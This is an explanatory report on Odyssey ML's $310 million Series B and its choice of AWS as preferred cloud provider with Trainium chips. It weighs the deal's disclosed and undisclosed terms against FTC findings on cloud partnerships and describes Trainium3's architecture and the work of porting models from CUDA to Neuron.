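# Odyssey ML's choice of AWS and Amazon's Trainium chips

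## The June 2026 funding round, the company and its need for computing

Odyssey ML (Odyssey) is an AI company in Palo Alto, California. It builds world models, which are AI models that predict how a scene will change over time and in response to actions, usually by generating video frame by frame. On 17 June 2026 Odyssey announced that it had raised $310 million from investors including Amazon. In the same release it named Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing over the internet, as its preferred cloud provider. It also said it would use Trainium, Amazon's family of AI chips. Until then Odyssey had relied mainly on chips from Nvidia, the market leader.

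### The round

Odyssey sold the shares in a Series B, the second of the lettered rounds young companies usually use to raise money from venture investors. The venture firm Natural Capital led the round, and Jay Zaveri, a general partner there, said it was the firm's largest investment so far. Besides Amazon, the investors included AMD Ventures (the investment arm of the chipmaker AMD), GV (formerly Google Ventures), the investment firm EQT and In-Q-Tel, a fund with links to the CIA. Kalita, reporting for Reuters the same day, gave the same size, valuation and lead investor. Press reports differ on whether Nvidia's venture arm also took part.

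The round valued Odyssey at $1.45 billion including the new capital, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*, a reprint of a Financial Times report. Investors call such a figure post-money: the value of the company before the round plus the cash that came in. The value before the round was therefore 1,450 − 310 = $1,140 million, and the new money's share of the company was

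310 ÷ 1,450 ≈ 0.214, or about 21%,

if all of it bought newly issued shares. (Had $1.45 billion been the value before the money arrived, the same $310 million would have bought less than 18%.) The 21% covers all the participants together. Odyssey did not say how much of it Amazon paid for.

Rounds of this size had become common in the field. Runway, which makes AI video tools, raised $315 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $5.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Odyssey took Nvidia's money* (2026). For Odyssey, though, the round was a large jump from its earlier funding.

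### The company

Oliver Cameron and Jeff Hawke founded Odyssey in late 2023. Both had worked on self-driving cars, Cameron as chief executive of Voyage and a vice-president at Cruise, and Hawke as a vice-president at Wayve, according to Odyssey's *Build something magical with us*. Odyssey's first cheque came from an investor who had known both founders for years and later wrote Air Street Press' *Odyssey raises $310M Series B for world models*. By June 2026 the company had about 55 staff in London, Zurich and Palo Alto.

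Odyssey's first market was film and games, and its first concern was data. In *A new frontier for generative models* (2024), Cameron argued that self-driving cars had become possible only through huge collections of real-world recordings, and that models that generate worlds would need something similar. So Odyssey sent people out on foot with a 25-pound backpack of six cameras and two laser scanners to record forests, caves and beaches that no car could reach. The company later turned to general simulators and added robotics, science and defence to the intended uses.

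EQT Ventures led an $18 million Series A in November 2024. eWeek's *'Undeniably New' AI-Generated Interactive, Real-Time Video From Startup With Pixar Connection* put the total raised by the following year at $27 million, and in June 2026 The Next Web gave roughly the same figure for everything before the Series B. The Next Web's figure is probably a little low, because Nvidia's venture arm and Samsung Next also invested in February 2026, and Cameron (2026), in *Odyssey Announces Investment from NVentures and Samsung Next*, did not disclose the amount. If the earlier rounds totaled $27 million, the Series B was more than eleven times as large.

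Odyssey opened its first live model, Odyssey-1, to the public in May 2025. In *Introducing Odyssey-1*, Cameron (2025) compared using it to exploring "a glitchy dream". Odyssey-2 followed in October 2025 and the larger Odyssey-2 Max in April 2026. The company also built Starchild-1, which generates sound together with the picture, and Agora-1, in which several players share one generated world. Odyssey-3, which can also control robots and cars, came out as a research preview in October 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*).

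### How a world model works

The core of a world model is a prediction that the system makes over and over. Write x₁ … xₜ for the frames so far and a₁ … aₜ for the user's actions so far. The model then draws the next frame from a probability distribution that depends on both:

xₜ₊₁ ~ p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, a₁ … aₜ)

Odyssey's *AI video you can both watch and interact with in real-time* (2025) sets out what happens in a live session:

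1. The user presses a key, taps the screen or moves a joystick, and the device sends that input over the internet to a data centre.
2. Chips there run the model on the new input and the history of frames, and the model generates the next frame.
3. The server streams that frame to the user's screen.
4. The new frame joins the history, and the loop begins again with whatever the user does next.

The model learns physical regularities from video, without anyone programming them in, because its predictions would otherwise go wrong. Cameron (2025), in *Introducing Odyssey-2*, gives the example of an ocean wave, where a few past frames contain enough information to work out the water's slope, curvature and speed. From these, the model can predict that the crest will advance and the foam will drift.

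A video generator such as OpenAI's Sora produces all the frames of a clip jointly, so early frames can depend on later ones. Cameron (2026) points out in *Introducing Odyssey-2 Max* that this rules out live interaction, because the later frames would depend on actions the user has not yet taken. A world model, by contrast, has to be causal, meaning that each frame depends only on what came before it. Odyssey first trained Odyssey-2 as an ordinary video model, then converted it to causal prediction in several further stages.

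The price of working this way is drift. Every generated frame becomes an input to the next prediction, so small errors accumulate, and after a while the model is working from pictures unlike anything in its training data. Odyssey held this in check in 2025 by giving Odyssey-1 its final training on video from a small set of places, at some cost in generality. A more general model would have fallen apart after 20 to 30 seconds, Cameron said in The Decoder's *Generative AI startup Odyssey demos interactive AI-generated video*, whereas the preview stayed consistent for about two and a half minutes. (Odyssey's own announcement claimed five minutes or more.)

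### Why it takes so much computing

AI companies need computing for training, which sets a model's internal numbers, or parameters, from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Both consist largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and companies do both on AI accelerators, chips designed for this kind of calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers count the work in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 grids takes about two billion FLOPs, because the result has a million entries and each entry needs a thousand multiplications and almost as many additions. Startups rarely buy large numbers of accelerators and instead rent them from a cloud provider, a company that runs data centres and charges customers to use the machines.

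Odyssey wants more computing power for training because scaling up has improved its models so far, at least in part, though the evidence comes mostly from one benchmark. Odyssey-2 Max has three times as many parameters as its predecessor, Odyssey-2 Pro, and used ten times as much computation in training. By Cameron's figures, it scored 58.52 on the physics section of VBench 2, a test of generated video, compared with 49.67 for Pro. On a second physics test, the score rose only slightly, from 91.67 to 93.02. Cameron also claims similar improvements in smoothness and consistency, but the accompanying scores show the larger model slightly behind on all three measures of those qualities.

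World models differ from language models in inference rather than in the length of their training runs. Large language models also train for weeks or months at a stretch, so Amazon overstated the contrast when it argued, in a June 2026 article promoting Trainium, that world models need long, uninterrupted training runs while language models can train "in bursts".

Serving a world model live requires both high throughput, the total number of frames the hardware generates each second, and low latency, a short delay between a user's action and the frame that reflects it. Odyssey-2 generates a frame every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second, and must continue for as long as the user stays connected. A chatbot's hardware, by contrast, can serve other people while its user reads the answer.

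The two demands also conflict. An operator can get more total work out of an accelerator by processing many users' requests as one batch, but requests that wait for a batch to fill come back late. Someone reading a chatbot's reply may not notice an extra half second, but someone steering through a scene will, because it lasts ten frames. Ordinary video generators face no such deadline. Cameron said they take one to two minutes of computing to make five seconds of footage, which is 12 to 24 times too slow for live use.

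World Labs, a rival developer, estimated in *RTFM* (2025) that applying current video methods directly to a live 4K stream at 60 frames a second would mean producing more than 100,000 tokens a second. A token is a small chunk of data that the model handles as a unit. Keeping the world consistent for an hour would mean drawing on more than 100 million tokens, which World Labs judged neither feasible nor affordable on the hardware of the day. It then got a more modest model to run at interactive speed on a single Nvidia H100, so the cost depends a good deal on engineering and on how much picture quality a developer will give up.

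Odyssey reduces computation in similar ways. Its diffusion models turn random noise into a picture over a series of passes, and Odyssey trained Odyssey-2 Max to need only a few. Its engineers also estimated from the start what the chips that would serve the model could deliver, and designed the model to fit. The choice of chip therefore matters while a company like this is still designing its model.

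### What Odyssey ran on before

Odyssey served the May 2025 preview from clusters of H100s in the United States and Europe. It reported speeds of up to 30 frames a second, delays as short as 40 milliseconds and an infrastructure cost of $1 to $2 per user-hour. The Decoder reported the same chips and cost. At 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, each frame cost about one to two thousandths of a cent.

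Odyssey said at the time that the cost was falling fast. Thirteen months later, Cameron told the Financial Times that the company's tools ran on Nvidia's newer H200 and B200 chips at $2 to $4 per person per hour, not counting training. This suggests that the savings went into bigger models rather than a lower bill. It doesn't prove that Odyssey became less efficient, because the models had grown a great deal in between and the two ranges may not cover the same things. At those rates, keeping a thousand people connected around the clock for a year would cost between $17.5 million and $35 million. Odyssey's reported funding before 2026 would have covered roughly one such year, with nothing left for training or salaries.

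For training, the company rented computing from Crusoe, a smaller cloud provider. In a customer story dated 8 July 2026, Crusoe (2026) described large training runs on H100 and H200 clusters, with the video data prepared on a cheaper Nvidia chip, the L40S. The story is dated three weeks after the AWS announcement, but the arrangement it describes probably predates the deal, because its example of Odyssey's work is Odyssey-2 Pro, which was already out in February. Cameron said that Odyssey-2 Max was trained on several hundred B200s but did not say whose they were.

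Crusoe also said Odyssey chose it after frustrating talks with "traditional hyperscaler cloud providers" (the largest cloud companies), which involved rigid multi-year contracts and little transparency. Crusoe named none of these providers, and it had every reason to make its larger competitors look bad. Still, AWS is a hyperscaler, and Odyssey objected to the kind of commitment that hyperscalers like to sell. Crusoe let Odyssey add capacity for short bursts, and said this made infrastructure costs up to 4.4 times lower. That figure is relative to paying for peak capacity all the time, not to what AWS would have charged. A company with $310 million may also mind a long contract less than one with $27 million.

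Odyssey said in June 2026 that it would use Trainium chips "in addition to other chips" and that AWS "will become the company's preferred cloud provider". Some press coverage left out the other chips. The Decoder's *Amazon, Nvidia, and AMD bet $310 million on AI startup* described Odyssey as simply running on Trainium, although Cameron's account was that its tools ran on Nvidia at the time. Amazon reported the same month that Odyssey had already run a world model on Trainium3, the newest generation of the chip. Odyssey later used Trainium3 to train Odyssey-3, according to 송 (2026), in *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다*.

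## What a preferred cloud provider is, and what Odyssey agreed to

Odyssey and Amazon have not published their contract. The only public information about its terms is one paragraph of the June 2026 funding announcement and a quotation in the announcement from Ron Diamant, the Amazon vice-president in charge of Trainium's design. Besides the promises about its preferred provider and Trainium, Odyssey said the two companies would work together on research and on selling to customers. Diamant added that they would optimize Odyssey's models for Amazon's chips.

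Odyssey also wrote that both companies "share a conviction that Trainium will enable industry-leading price performance". This is a prediction and does not commit AWS to any particular price or speed.

### Preferred, primary and exclusive providers

A startup with an exclusive cloud provider agrees to buy computing only from that provider. A primary provider usually gets most of the work, or the most important part of it. With a preferred provider, the customer says it will favour that provider, without promising to buy a set amount or to avoid other providers. Companies choose these labels themselves, and the contract can be stronger or weaker than the label suggests.

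When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft "will become our exclusive cloud provider". OpenAI then had to move its existing systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, cites a change in OpenAI's public code that suggests the move was still going on 17 months later.

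That exclusivity has since ended. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) described Microsoft as its "primary cloud partner". OpenAI's products still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need, but OpenAI can now serve customers through any cloud. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). A startup can promise to buy computing from one company without promising to sell through one company, and vice versa.

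In September 2023, Amazon said that AWS would become the "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads" for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads there. In April 2026, Anthropic still called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", and Amazon used the same phrase. Anthropic did not repeat the plan to run most of its workloads on AWS in its 2026 announcement, and described a strategy "with workloads spread across a range of chips".

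A primary provider need not even have the largest contract. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported that Anthropic had committed to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon, whether or not it uses the capacity. (The two totals may cover different numbers of years.)

Anthropic has also had a preferred cloud provider, the status Odyssey has given AWS. In February 2023 Google Cloud (2023) announced that Anthropic had selected it as "its preferred cloud provider". Google said it intended to build large clusters of GPUs and TPUs (Google's own AI accelerators) for Anthropic. Google's preferred status did not stop Anthropic from signing a bigger deal with a direct competitor less than eight months later, when it named AWS its primary provider and Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion. Anthropic kept using Google, however, and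 later promised it more money than it promised Amazon, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the Google arrangement "ancient news".

The public wording would allow Odyssey to do the same. Odyssey has said at most that it will favour AWS when it needs computing, without naming a quantity. AWS has not publicly promised a price or priority access to computing capacity. The contract may well be stricter, for instance by giving AWS the right to match a competitor's offer, but neither company has said so.

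The label itself has some value to a cloud company. FTC staff found that one partnership called for the cloud company to be described as the AI developer's primary provider, and that the two sides negotiated over this kind of branding in at least one partnership. Another cloud company wrote in an internal document that its association with an AI developer had attracted customers. AWS can likewise point to Odyssey when it talks to other companies that build world models, so Amazon has a reason to want the announcement even if Odyssey's bills stay small.

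### Choosing a cloud and choosing a chip

AWS rents out Nvidia GPUs as well as Trainium, as Amazon stressed in its June 2026 article about world models. Odyssey could therefore move all its work to AWS and keep using the kind of chip it already knew. But Amazon offered Trainium only through its own cloud when the FTC staff wrote their report, so a developer that wanted the chip had to become an AWS customer.

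Every sentence in the announcement would still be true if Odyssey used AWS as its main provider but spent little on Trainium. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Odyssey spends $60 million a year on computing, $50 million of it with AWS. If $45 million of the AWS bill goes on Nvidia GPUs, the remaining $5 million, or about 8% of Odyssey's computing spending, goes on Trainium.

Odyssey wrote, "In addition to other chips, Odyssey will also use AWS Trainium chips". This obliges Odyssey to use some Trainium chips and AWS to supply them. The statement gives no amount or date, and doesn't specify whether the chips are for training, inference or both.

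Press summaries changed this sentence in several ways:

- The Decoder wrote that Odyssey "runs on Amazon's Trainium chips", which makes Trainium sound like the company's main platform. The present tense is easier to defend than it looks, because Odyssey had run a model on Trainium3 by that month. But running one model on a chip is a much smaller thing than running a company on it.
- Verdict wrote that Odyssey would use "a range of chips from AWS". Odyssey did not say who would supply the other chips. They could be Nvidia GPUs from AWS, Nvidia GPUs from another provider such as Crusoe, or something else.
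- Kalita, for Reuters, wrote that the deal gives Odyssey "access" to chips such as Trainium. This is the safest of the three, and slightly weaker than what Odyssey said, since a customer can have access to a chip and never use it.

The phrase "in addition to other chips" is compatible with very heavy use of Trainium, so it doesn't show that Odyssey planned only a small trial. Anthropic used similar wording in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon*, its 2023 announcement of Amazon's investment, where it said it would use Amazon's chips "in addition to existing solutions for model training and deployment". By April 2026 it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon invested much more in Anthropic than in Odyssey, however, so Anthropic is otherwise a poor guide to Odyssey.

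Amazon built Trainium for large AI workloads in general, including world models. In Amazon's June article, Diamant said, "We're not building a transformer or world-model accelerator". (A transformer is the design behind most large language models.) So "purpose-built", which the announcement uses once in Odyssey's own text and once in Diamant's quotation, does not mean that Amazon designed the chip specifically for world models.

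### Joint research, joint selling and optimization

The two companies promised only to "collaborate" on research. They named no subject, budget or staff, and did not say who would own the results. At least one of the partnerships that the FTC examined let employees join the partner's teams and spend most of their time there, and one company called such employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Several of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to the developer's core technology, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. It matters whether Odyssey has granted anything similar, because Amazon builds its own AI models and could become a competitor.

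Odyssey agreed to work with AWS on "go-to-market efforts to make these use cases more accessible to customers". This could be as little as a joint appearance at a conference. It could also mean that AWS salespeople bring in customers, or that Odyssey's models join Amazon Bedrock, a service through which AWS customers use models from many developers. Such terms can restrict the developer. FTC staff described a partnership in which the developer effectively had to keep its models on the partner's cloud as good and as current as those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model through its own service first. Odyssey has not announced a Bedrock listing, revenue sharing or any condition on where it releases its models.

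In December 2026, Odyssey showed Odyssey-3 in Las Vegas while AWS held its annual re:Invent conference there, which may have been a result of the selling clause. 송 reported the showing and wrote that more than ten companies building robots and other physical AI systems had licensed the model. Odyssey can license a model through its own staff, so AWS may not have brought in those customers.

The clause on optimization appears only in Diamant's quotation, where the two companies are to "collaborate on optimizing their models on our silicon". To optimize a model for a chip, engineers rewrite parts of the model's code so its calculations suit the chip's memory and arithmetic units. Both companies would have to contribute engineering time, though Diamant did not say how much. Only Odyssey's models would change to fit Amazon's chips. Anthropic has a broader arrangement. It works with Annapurna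 Labs, Amazon's chip-design unit, on future generations of Trainium, so its needs can influence the chip itself.

Optimizing for Trainium may tie Odyssey to Amazon more firmly than naming AWS its preferred provider does. Developers run models on Trainium through Amazon's Neuron software, which works only with Amazon's chips. Code that Odyssey tunes for Trainium would need rewriting for any other accelerator. FTC staff have said of AI developers generally that those who depend on a chip available from only one cloud have to pay for two moves if they leave, one to a new cloud and one to a new chip.

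Nvidia's software, CUDA, has the same limitation, so a company that has used only Nvidia's chips is tied to a supplier too. If Odyssey keeps working code for both, it can bargain with each supplier, at the cost of maintaining two versions. If it lets the Nvidia version fall behind, it has exchanged one dependence for another, and the new one comes with a single cloud attached. (Developers can rent Nvidia's chips from many providers.)

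### What the FTC found in larger partnerships

The best public evidence of what such contracts contain comes from the FTC. In January 2024 it ordered five companies to provide information on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Staff published their report a year later, with the companies' confidential details redacted. The report gives the staff's views, not the Commission's, and doesn't judge whether anyone broke the law. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a law firm's commentary, called the report's policy significance uncertain under the Trump administration as of August 2025, but its description of the contracts is still useful.

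Staff found that the contracts required AI developers to spend a large part of the cloud company's investment on that company's own cloud, which staff called circular spending. The cloud company pays cash for shares, and the developer pays much of that cash back in cloud bills over several years. The cloud company keeps the shares, and much of what it contributed is in effect computing. According to public reports, Anthropic's first commitment to AWS was $4 billion over five years, the same amount Amazon had agreed to invest.

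At least one of the cloud companies had said publicly that its investments and cloud contracts were separate and handled by different teams. Staff doubted this because internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it risked little by building data centres for its partner, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the partner ran out of money.

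Staff also found that some of the discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones. They cited Google's public offer of about 56% off some GPU machines for a three-year commitment, and an industry guide's figure of 6% as a reasonable discount for a customer committing $1 million a year to AWS. They could not tell how the partners' discounts compared with those that other large customers negotiate privately.

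At least one cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major AI developer from training its models only on a competitor's chips. The public version of the report does not name the company. Amazon would have the same motive with Odyssey, which had relied mainly on Nvidia, but this is an inference from the fact that Amazon designs chips.

Neither company has said publicly whether Odyssey must spend any of Amazon's investment on AWS. FTC staff cautioned against assuming that their findings apply to other partnerships. A venture firm led Odyssey's round, so Amazon may have had less power to set conditions than it had with Anthropic. On the other hand, Odyssey has only 55 people and much less to bargain with than Anthropic did. The FTC's findings are a good reason to ask whether Odyssey accepted a spending commitment, but they are weak evidence that it did.

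### What the companies have not disclosed

The companies have left five facts out of their public statements, and each of them could change how one reads the deal.

The first is whether Odyssey promised to spend a minimum amount. If it did not, "preferred" means little more than an intention, and Odyssey can leave as soon as someone makes a better offer. If it promised $155 million, half of the new money would be committed to one supplier. A minimum also moves risk from the cloud company to the customer, who has to pay even if it loses its users. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, raised this problem for Anthropic, whose margins could come under heavy pressure if demand slows. Odyssey is far smaller and would have less money to cover a shortfall.

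The length of the deal matters almost as much as its size. A commitment of $100 million over one year would probably cover most of Odyssey's computing. Over five years, it would be $20 million a year, near the low end of the cost of keeping a thousand people connected around the clock, before any spending on training. A long contract can also outlast the chips it starts with. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement runs for ten years and covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later generations. If Odyssey signed a similar agreement, it was relying on chips it had not yet been able to test.

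Discounts and credits affect what the choice of Trainium can tell anyone else. (Credits are sums that a cloud company lets a customer spend on its services without paying.) The Next Web noted that it was unclear whether Odyssey believed in the chips or simply got better terms. A customer with a discount d gets 1 ÷ (1 − d) times as much computing for its money, so 56% off, the rate Google advertised, would stretch a budget by

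1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3 times.

If AWS took that much off Trainium and nothing off Nvidia GPUs, Trainium would be cheaper for Odyssey even if it did only half as much work per dollar at list prices. Odyssey's decision would then be sensible, but customers paying list price could not use it as a guide. If Odyssey received credits, a better guide would be whether it chose to pay for Trainium after they ran out.

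It is also unknown whether AWS has set aside any chips for Odyssey. A reservation would bind AWS as well as its customer, and it would matter a lot to a company that has to generate 20 frames a second for every connected user. Capacity was scarce in 2023, when one of the cloud companies in the FTC's study wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed "bursts of GPU capacity" and were unable to sign long contracts. Odyssey was in roughly this position when it rented from Crusoe. If AWS guaranteed Odyssey a large block of Trainium chips, Odyssey may have chosen them because they were available, regardless of their speed or price. Without a guarantee, Odyssey could still have to wait for machines at its preferred provider.

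The split between Trainium and GPUs would be the most useful detail for judging Trainium. If Trainium handled 5% of Odyssey's work, the deal would be mainly a cloud contract with a chip trial attached, while at 80% Odyssey's products would depend on the chip. The split could also differ between training and inference. Moving inference to Trainium would show more confidence, because a live service has to work every day, whereas a company can choose new chips for each training run. Odyssey has since trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, so Trainium was not in the announcement only for show, but that doesn't show what share of Odyssey's computing runs on Amazon's chips.

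## How Trainium3 works and how it compares with Nvidia's chips

AWS opened Trainium3, the generation Odyssey has used, to all customers in December 2025. Testers most often compare it with Nvidia's GB300, a system that joins 72 GPUs. A Trainium3 chip is rated about half as fast as one of those GPUs, but it costs Amazon less than half as much to own. The better buy depends on how much of the rated speed a customer's model can reach, how much engineering that takes, and what AWS charges.

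### Inside the chip

A Trainium3 chip contains eight identical processors, which Amazon calls NeuronCores. Each has four kinds of computing unit. The Tensor Engine multiplies matrices (grids of numbers). *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), a report for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that matrix multiplication accounts for more than 80% of the arithmetic and power in a modern language model. The Vector Engine handles calculations in which each result depends on many inputs, such as an average. The Scalar Engine applies a function to one number at a time, and the GpSimd engine runs ordinary C++ code for other calculations.

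The Tensor Engine is a square array of 128 × 128 small multipliers. According to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a multiplication goes like this:

1. The engine loads a block of one matrix into the array, where each multiplier holds its own number in place.
2. It streams the other matrix across the array. Each multiplier multiplies the passing number by the one it holds, and the array adds up the products.
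3. The totals land in a small memory called PSUM. If the matrices are too big for one pass, the engine repeats the process with the next block and adds the new totals to the old ones.

Engineers call this a systolic array. It is efficient because the engine fetches each number once and then uses it in many multiplications.

With 8-bit numbers, each multiplier handles four pairs per clock cycle instead of one. The clock runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second, and a multiplication plus an addition counts as two FLOPs, so the peak speed of one core is

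128 × 128 × 4 × 2 × 2.4 billion ≈ 315 trillion FLOPs per second.

Eight cores reach about 2,517 trillion, or 2.5 petaFLOPs per second. The largest Trainium3 system, an UltraServer with 144 chips, reaches 362 petaFLOPs.

Eight bits can distinguish only 256 values. To preserve more detail, the chip works with groups of 32 numbers that share a scale factor. Many developers still train in 16-bit formats, which are more forgiving, and there Trainium3 is no real advance on its predecessor:

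| Per chip | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 8 bits (trillion FLOPs per second) | 1,299 | 2,517 |
| Peak speed at 16 bits (trillion FLOPs per second) | 667 | 671 |
| High-bandwidth memory (GiB) | 96 | 144 |
| Bandwidth of that memory (TB per second) | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| On-chip working memory (MiB) | 224 | 256 |
| Links to other chips (TB per second) | 1.28 | 2.56 |

The figures come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. Patel and colleagues explain that Amazon's designers doubled the 8-bit speed within the same area and power budget partly by keeping the 16-bit speed unchanged. They write that Anthropic has the skills to train in 8 bits, but the average developer knows only 16-bit training.

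The table also helps explain Amazon's (2025) launch claim that a Trainium3 UltraServer offers up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 one. The new system has 144 chips instead of 64, or 2.25 times as many, and each chip is 1.94 times as fast at 8 bits, which together gives 4.4. The increase in the number of chips therefore contributes more than the increase in each chip's speed, and at 16 bits it accounts for nearly all of the gain.

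The cores work from on-chip memory, which is fast but small. Each has 32 MiB, called SBUF, for the data in use, besides its 2 MiB of PSUM. The model's parameters sit in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. A GB300 GPU has about twice as much of it as a Trainium3 chip. Dividing Trainium3's peak speed by its memory bandwidth shows when this memory becomes the bottleneck:

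2,517 trillion FLOPs ÷ 4.9 trillion bytes ≈ 514 FLOPs per byte.

An 8-bit parameter takes up one byte, and the model does two FLOPs with it for each token. The chip therefore has to process about 257 tokens together before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. A chatbot produces one token at a time for each user, so its operator has to batch hundreds of users to reach that number. A world model can process all the tokens of a frame in one pass. World Labs' estimate for live 4K video implies more than 1,600 tokens per frame, so such a model would probably use the matrix engine better than a chatbot serving a handful of people. But it also has to read the history of earlier frames from memory, which could limit its speed over a long session.

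Amazon's NeuronLink connections join the chips of an UltraServer. Each chip can exchange 2.56 TB a second with the others, about half the speed of its own high-bandwidth memory. In Trainium2 systems, each chip connected only to its neighbours in a grid, so data for a distant chip had to pass through others. Trainium3 systems add switches that connect every chip to every other. Separate cores on the chip handle this traffic, whereas on an Nvidia GPU the cores that calculate also run the communication, and engineers have to divide them between the two jobs.

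The 362-petaFLOP system is the most powerful Trainium3 system. Patel and colleagues describe it as two liquid-cooled racks, but they expected most of the Trainium3 chips delivered in 2026 to go into an air-cooled version with 64 chips, which peaks at about 161 petaFLOPs.

### Tiles and threads

A GPU programmer traditionally writes instructions for a single thread, which handles a few numbers, and the GPU runs many thousands of threads at once. While some threads wait for data, the hardware switches to others, so the GPU loses little time. This design comes from graphics, where a chip computes the colours of millions of pixels more or less independently.

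A Trainium programmer works with tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix. One instruction can multiply a 128 × 512 tile by a 512 × 512 tile, which takes about 67 million FLOPs. A few large cores working on big tiles have less control overhead than many small cores. In exchange, software has to decide when to load each tile into on-chip memory, where to put it and which engine should process it, and the Tensor Engine sits idle if the software gets this schedule wrong.

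The two designs have moved closer together. Starting in 2017, Nvidia added units for matrix work to its GPUs, then hardware that moves whole tiles between memories, then a dedicated memory for running totals. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, also for SemiAnalysis, see these as additions to an old design, whereas Amazon started from tiles. Their measurements partly support this view. Trainium3 could use its full memory bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data, which they found Nvidia's GPUs could not do. Diamant and other Amazon engineers taught them the architecture and helped validate the experiments, which makes mistakes about the chip less likely but also means that the supplier was involved in the test.

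Chen and colleagues also say that the design used to make software "a humongous challenge" but no longer does. This overstates the improvement, as their own firm's training trial a month earlier suggests. But a world model may be one of the easier workloads, because it draws a frame of the same size every 50 milliseconds with the same sequence of calculations, which a compiler can plan in advance.

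### Moving a model from CUDA to Neuron

Most developers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and rarely use CUDA directly. PyTorch sends each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, to CUDA on Nvidia's GPUs and to Neuron on Trainium. It now connects to Trainium through a component called TorchNeuron.

Chen and Patel (2026), who tried the software for SemiAnalysis, say in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that, at a high level, porting a model only requires changing the device name in the code from "cuda" to "neuron". How much more work is needed depends on the model.

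Neuron does not have its own version of every PyTorch operation. According to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?*, in the default mode a missing operation runs on the server's ordinary processor, with a warning. The model still works, but data has to move from the accelerator to that processor and back. The delay is tolerable in an experiment, but in a live world model, one such transfer on every pass could use up a good part of the 50 milliseconds available for a frame.

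Neuron also compiles the model into instructions for the chip. In PyTorch's default "eager" mode, it compiles and runs each operation separately, so a developer can stop anywhere and inspect the numbers. To make the model run faster, the developer can have Neuron compile it as one program, which lets the compiler combine operations and plan how data moves between them. The compiler has to split the program wherever the next step depends on the data, as in "stop refining this frame once it looks clean", and each split slows the model somewhat. If the compiler captures an operation that it can't translate, compilation fails.

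A change in the shape of the data can also trigger a new compilation. A world model's history grows by one frame each time it generates a frame, so in a straightforward implementation the data's shape would keep changing. Engineers can avoid this by keeping the history at a fixed length and padding it at the start of a session. Neuron stores compiled programs and reuses them, so using a few fixed lengths adds little compilation time after the first run.

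Kernels usually take the most skill. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on the chip, and companies that want the best performance write the important ones by hand. Engineers have to rewrite CUDA kernels in NKI, Amazon's kernel language, and think in tiles instead of threads. A kernel used in training also needs a second version for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change.

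Writing kernels by hand can make models run faster. Patel and colleagues reported AWS's estimates for the new PyTorch software at launch, all at 16-bit precision. On ordinary language models, automatic compilation reached 43% of the chip's peak speed, and hand-written kernels reached about 60%. On mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, automatic compilation reached 20% to 30%, and hand-written kernels more than 40%. By these estimates, a good kernel team could make a familiar model run roughly 1.4 times as fast. The gain could be larger on an unfamiliar model, for which Amazon has had less reason to tune its compiler.

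Large models also have to be split across chips. TorchNeuron supports PyTorch's standard tools for this, but on Trainium the basic unit is the NeuronCore rather than the whole chip. At launch, PyTorch could treat at most two cores, a quarter of the chip, as one device. That device had 36 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB on an H100, so researchers had to start splitting models at a smaller size than they were used to. Patel and colleagues said that Anthropic's engineers liked the fine control but that ordinary researchers would not. AWS planned to offer the whole chip as one device by mid-2026.

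Finally, the developer has to check that the ported model behaves like the original. The results will not match digit for digit, because combining operations changes how the chip rounds intermediate results and Neuron runs 64-bit calculations at 32 bits. The two chipmakers' four-bit formats differ more. Nvidia's format uses a finely adjustable scale factor for every 16 numbers, while the one Trainium3 supports in hardware uses a factor for every 32 numbers that must be a power of two. Rounding errors are therefore larger on Trainium3, and models need more careful preparation.

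AWS checks Neuron's operations against PyTorch's own test suite. These tests catch operations that are plainly wrong, but not the combined effect of thousands of tiny differences. Developers usually compare two versions of a model layer by layer, within a tolerance, and then compare the finished outputs. Comparing outputs is harder with world models, because drift can turn a rounding difference in an early frame into visibly different scenes on two chips, even if both chips are working correctly. Odyssey would need to compare picture quality and stability over many sessions, as it would for two versions of its model.

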